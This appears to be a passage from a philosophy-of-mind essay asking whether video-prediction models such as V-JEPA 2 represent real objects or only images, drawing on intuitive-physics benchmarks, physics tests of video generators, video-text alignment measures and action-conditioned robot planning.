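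Images also let a model represent particular things that nobody has described. Given a photograph of a dog named Rex, a vision-language model could form a state about Rex. A text-only model could do this only if someone had written about him. The photograph would give the vision-language model a new referent without changing what its general dog state is about.

The general state would change its referent only if training favoured the picture over what people say when the two differ, and training on captions often does the reverse. If a witness captions the photograph of the five-legged dog "a dog with four legs", training a model to predict captions rewards it for repeating the mistake. Training it to predict the missing part of the photograph would reward it for predicting the fifth leg, whatever the witness wrote.

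## What video prediction adds

A model trained on video has to predict what a dog will do next when the missing part is the next second of a clip, which a model that fills in missing parts of photographs never has to do. For that prediction, a state that tracks the dog seems more useful than one that tracks its current image, because the dog will still be there after its image has changed.

### Predicting pixels or a summary

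Video models usually learn by filling in hidden parts of a clip. Some, such as VideoMAEv2, predict the hidden pixels, so they are scored even on details that nobody could predict. Suppose the wind is equally likely to bend a blade of grass left or right. The prediction with the lowest average squared error is a faint blade in both places, although the real blade bends only one way. In a clip of a dog crossing a field, most of the error may come from the grass, even if the model predicts the dog well.

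Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, use grass and leaves as examples of what a model should be free to ignore. Their model, developed at Meta, is a JEPA, so it predicts embeddings instead of pixels. Training minimises

‖p(f(visible part)) − f̄(hidden part)‖₁,

where f is the encoder that produces the embeddings, p is the predictor, and the bars with the subscript 1 mean that one adds up the absolute differences. The target encoder, f̄, is a slowly updated average of earlier versions of f, and training doesn't adjust it directly to reduce the error. This helps to prevent the model from succeeding by giving every clip the same embedding. V-JEPA 2 learned in this way from more than a million hours of internet video, without any text.

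The encoder can give both positions of the grass the same embedding, so that the wind causes no prediction error. This resembles the constancy mechanisms that Schulte used to explain distal content. But ignoring unpredictable details doesn't guarantee that what remains is about the world, because predictable features aren't always distal. A television channel's logo in the corner of the screen is easy to predict but belongs only to the image. Real events, such as a gust of wind, may also be impossible to predict.

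### Why objects help to predict video

Suppose a dog walks behind a shed and comes out on the other side two seconds later. At 30 frames per second, a camera records 60 frames without the dog. A model that looked only at the latest frame would have no reason to predict the dog's return. To predict it, a model needs a state that preserves something like the dog's position and speed while the dog is out of view. Since the dog doesn't appear in the current frame, that state can't be about its current image.

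Changes of viewpoint provide a similar reason. As a camera moves around a dog, its outline changes from a profile to a face, but one three-dimensional shape explains all the views. Movement also helps distinguish properties that are hard to tell apart in a single image, such as an animal's size and its distance.

Video partly avoids a problem with captioned photographs, where the nearest common cause of the pixels and the words may be the photograph rather than the scene it shows. Two frames of a dog recorded a second apart are separate images, and the dog is a common cause of both. The camera is also a common cause, so a scratch on the lens would appear in both frames. But if the camera turns, the scratch stays in the same part of the image while the dog moves across it, so treating the two differently helps a model predict later frames.

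A defender of proximal content can still reply that the state producing the prediction means "a dog-shaped patch will appear on the right in two seconds". Once the camera can move, that content has to become a long list of the patches that would appear from each position. The list is more complicated than "there is a dog behind the shed", but it gives the same predictions. Video therefore strengthens the case for distal content only if there is a reason to prefer the simpler description, such as Schulte's naturalness condition.

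### What surprises a video model

Developmental psychologists test whether infants expect objects to persist by showing them events that would violate that expectation. In an example from Quanta Magazine (2025), many six-month-olds are surprised when someone hides a glass of water behind a board and then moves the board through the place where the glass should be.

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2, in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*. They showed the model the start of a video, had it predict the embeddings of the following frames, and measured the error, which they called surprise. The videos came in pairs, one showing a possible event and the other an impossible one. The model was right if its error was higher for the impossible event.

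V-JEPA was right for 98% of the pairs in IntPhys, a set of simple computer-generated scenes, but only 66% in GRASP and 62% in InfLevel, two other sets. Guessing would give 50%. VideoMAEv2 and two models that answered in text, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did only slightly better than untrained networks. The researchers chose the number of starting frames that gave each model its best score, so all of these figures are somewhat high.

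The ability didn't require much data. A version of V-JEPA trained on only 128 hours of different videos still scored above 70% on every property in IntPhys. But V-JEPA did better on tests of whether objects persist and keep their shape than on tests of how they interact. It did not reliably beat untrained networks on solidity and collisions. Garrido and colleagues suggest that such interactions may be rare in the training videos, or that a system may need to handle objects itself to learn about them.

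*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) was designed to be harder, with realistic scenes, moving cameras and longer periods in which objects are hidden. Each scene has four videos. In one scene, for example, a ball rolls down a path with or without a brick in the way, and either bounces back or continues. It can bounce back only if the brick is there and continue only if it isn't. A model that predicted bouncing less accurately whether or not the brick was there would be right about the pair without the brick and wrong about the pair with it.

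| Model | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, held-out videos |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98% | 55% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87% | 56% |
| Cosmos | 85% | 49% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56% | 56% |
| People | – | 92% |

The original IntPhys also used sets of four, so a preference for one kind of motion can't explain V-JEPA's 98%. The model must have combined information from before and after an object disappeared. But that ability barely carried over to the harder scenes. Bordes and colleagues think memory is one reason, since V-JEPA models typically process only three or four seconds of video at a time. Cosmos, which Bordes and colleagues classify as a pixel predictor, did nearly as well as V-JEPA 2 on the easier test. This also weakens the claim that learned summaries are essential.

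These scores are from 2025. A later experiment on V-JEPA 2 shows that there is also a problem with measuring surprise. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, simulated a sphere falling towards either a solid platform or a gap. The sphere then either stopped at the platform's height or kept falling.

| | Sphere stops | Sphere keeps falling |
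|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | Possible, higher error | Impossible, lower error |
| Gap | Impossible, higher error | Possible, lower error |

Across 256 versions of the scene, the average error was higher when the sphere stopped, whether or not there was anything to stop it. The model therefore seemed to detect the impossible event over the gap and miss it on the platform. Using a fixed error threshold to label single videos as impossible gave the right answer 81% of the time for the gap and 27% for the platform. In other clips, changing the colours throughout lowered the error, although the physical events were the same.

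A high prediction error shows that a video was hard to predict, but not necessarily that it broke a law of physics. Nor does a low error show that the model lacks physical information. Hristov and colleagues trained a simple classifier on V-JEPA 2's embeddings of the IntPhys 2 videos, and it distinguished possible from impossible events 57.9% of the time, compared with 49.2% for VideoMAEv2. The V-JEPA 2 embeddings therefore seem to contain a modest amount of physical information, though accuracy fell to 54.8% when the researchers used only videos with their original colours and brightness.

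One can also check where the error rises. If a ball vanishes, the error should rise where the ball ought to be. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (Xu and Cai, 2026) compares the error over the whole video with the error at the place and time of the violation. For a V-JEPA model trained on video from young children's head cameras, the two measures disagreed on 43 of 150 pairs. In 19 of these, the model was right over the whole video but wrong at the violation, so its correct answer came from something else in the scene.

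The type of video might also matter. Another V-JEPA model learned from 472 hours of video from three children's head cameras, and Xu and Cai report it did poorly on IntPhys 2. An opinion paper, *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025), argues that vision alone may not be enough. But models trained on far more video also did poorly on IntPhys 2, so this result can't show whether models need another sense, more memory or a better way of learning.

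### Realistic video and accurate physics

Video generators have to produce every pixel, so their mistakes are easier to see. In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model* (2024), Kang and colleagues trained generators on simulated videos of simple shapes moving according to known laws. The generators did well on cases like those in their training data, but in unfamiliar cases they tended to copy the most similar training example instead of applying the general law. The test needed unfamiliar cases because, at a familiar speed, copying an example and applying the law would produce the same video.

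The same comparison can be made with real scenes, though with less control. In *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2026) filmed 66 kinds of event, including collisions and flowing liquids, and had video generators continue the footage. They scored how closely the generated motion matched the real motion, with 100% meaning that it matched as well as a second real recording of the same event would. The best of the models originally tested scored 29.5%, according to the project's page, *Physics IQ Benchmark*. The models did better with fluids than with solid objects, and a video could look realistic and still get the physics wrong.

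Some of the shortfall may come from the test. *InfiniteWorld* (2026) reports that a later audit, *Physics-IQ Verified* (2026), found that ambiguous prompts, the choice of measures and how they are averaged affect the scores.

Newer generators make better-looking videos but still get physics wrong. *Principia* (2026) tests whether two quantities that should be equal in a real event are equal in a generated one. Two balls dropped together from the same height, for instance, should land at about the same time. Six generators, including Google's Veo 3.1, scored about 0.8 on a test of visual quality but below 0.5 on this one. The two scales aren't directly comparable, so the size of the gap means little. But *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (2026) also found a gap. It measured positions and angles in videos from eight generators on 40 tasks, and generators that kept a scene consistent from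 frame to frame often failed the physical tests.

These failures show that the generators predict some events badly, but not what their states are about. A real video never shows a ball passing through a table, so a generator that shows this is wrong about both balls and videos. A better test would use cases where videos and the world differ, as text and the world would if Poland moved its capital. In films, for example, crashed cars explode far more often than real ones do, so a model that predicts an explosion might be right about films and wrong about cars. Developers can hide this difference by choosing what the model learns from. Assran and colleagues, for instance, filtered their largest collection of YouTube videos partly to remove cartoon-like clips.

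### Agreement between video and text

If video helps a model to represent objects, one might expect video models to agree with text-only models more than image models do. Zhu, Han and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dynamic Reflections* with 1,024 short YouTube videos, each captioned by ten people. They used the mutual nearest-neighbour score with k = 10, the same measure that gave 0.16 for pictures and text in 2024.

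With one frame and one caption per video, the best image model scored about 0.21. Averaging its embeddings over eight frames raised this to 0.22. The highest score came from VideoMAEv2, which was trained without text. With more frames and all ten captions, the best scores approached 0.4 without any retraining.

Zhu and colleagues summarised the results with the formula

score = S − (F × f^(−α) + C × c^(−β)),

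where f is the number of frames, c is the number of captions, and the other letters are constants fitted to each pair of models. S is the score that the pair would approach with unlimited frames and captions. For the image model DINOv2, S is 0.37, F is 0.05, C is 0.13, α is 1.76 and β is 1.4. Going from one frame to eight therefore adds about 0.05 to the score, while going from one caption to ten adds about 0.12. Much of the improvement comes from better descriptions, not from the video.

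For VideoMAEv2, extra frames help more (F is 0.15), but S is only 0.41. DINOv2 achieves most of the agreement between video and text by averaging separate frames, and the average would be the same if the video ran backwards. So most of the agreement doesn't depend on motion. Balestriero and LeCun also found that averaging frames helps, raising the score from 0.148 to 0.167 on a different set of clips. They suggest that the frames are several observations of one scene, and that averaging removes details specific to each. Using a rotation fitted only on photographs and captions, they picked the right clip out of 1,000 for 16.5% of captions, so the agreement on videos is evidently much like the agreement on photographs.

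Zhu and colleagues tested temporal order with captions such as "A red circle appears after a blue circle". In the language models, the nearest caption tended to be "A blue circle appears after a red circle", which has the same words but describes the opposite order. The caption with the same meaning, "A blue circle appears before a red circle", was farther away. In a separate test with real videos, they rewrote captions to put the events in the wrong order. Agreement fell slightly. The drop was largest for the models that had agreed best with text, so these models may capture some information about order.

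The more careful measurements also resemble those for images. After correcting for model size, Gröger and colleagues found that CKA between video and language models didn't rise with the models' ability. The neighbour score did rise with the language model's ability, but only when they used the two largest of four VideoMAE models. They think the smaller video models limited agreement. Koepke and colleagues enlarged the gallery to 100,000 videos. Agreement about the ten nearest neighbours fell as the gallery grew, but agreement about the nearest 1% stayed stable. Better language models agreed only slightly more with the video model. Video and text therefore agree mainly about broad similarities, as images and text do.

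VideoMAEv2 had the highest agreement with text in one study but scored close to chance on tests of physical events in others. A model may be able to agree with a caption just by recognising that a video shows a dog in a park, but that isn't enough to predict where the dog will be after it passes behind a tree. Agreement with text is therefore a poor test of whether video gives a model better states about persisting objects.

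### Predicting the results of actions

V-JEPA 2 learned only by watching. When two things usually move together, like a cup and its shadow, passive video can leave it unclear which depends on the other. Someone who pushes the cup will see the shadow follow, and someone who moves the lamp will see the shadow move while the cup stays still. Actions can therefore separate causes that a passive observer might rarely see separately.

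Assran and colleagues also built a version that takes actions into account, V-JEPA 2-AC. They left the video encoder unchanged and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. The predictor receives the current embedding, the position of the arm and a proposed movement, and predicts the embedding of the next frame. To move a cup, the robot receives a photograph of the cup in the right place. The system then looks for the movements whose predicted result is closest to the embedding of that photograph:

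best movements = argmin over a of ‖predicted embedding after a − embedding of the goal photograph‖.

The robot makes one move, checks the result and plans again (The Decoder, *Meta's latest model highlights the challenge AI faces in long-term planning*). Robot arms in two laboratories picked up and moved unfamiliar objects this way, although the model had no training data from either laboratory.

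Unlike in the tests of surprise, the model's predictions now guide behaviour, and a bad prediction can make the robot miss the cup. Williams and Gładziejewski require a representation to be used in this way. If someone moves the cup, the next frame changes the model's states and the robot changes its plan, so the states also have the live connection to the world that Cojocariu thinks text-only models lack.

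Other models of this type also use information about actions. Hristov and colleagues gave three of them the wrong action while keeping the observed outcome the same, and the prediction error rose in every case. The error also rose when they changed the colours without moving the simulated objects, so the models' predictions depend on how the scene looks as well as on what an action does.

The goal photograph raises the distality problem again. If someone held the photograph in front of the robot's camera, the current embedding would be very close to the goal, so the system would presumably stop, even though the cup hadn't moved. This would be a mistake if the system's states are about the cup, but a success if they are about the image. The same trick could fool a person for a moment, so it doesn't show that the states are only about images. But a person who wanted the cup moved would try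 again after noticing the photograph, whereas V-JEPA 2-AC's goal is defined entirely by the embedding.

Its training doesn't settle the matter either, because the predictor learned from recordings of actions it hadn't chosen, and the robot's successes and failures never changed it. The language model in the SayCan project likewise planned a robot's tasks without learning from the results. If training instead rewarded the system only when the cup had really moved, a state that tracked the cup would be more useful than one that a picture of the cup could satisfy. Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory would then give us good reason to say that the state was about the cup.
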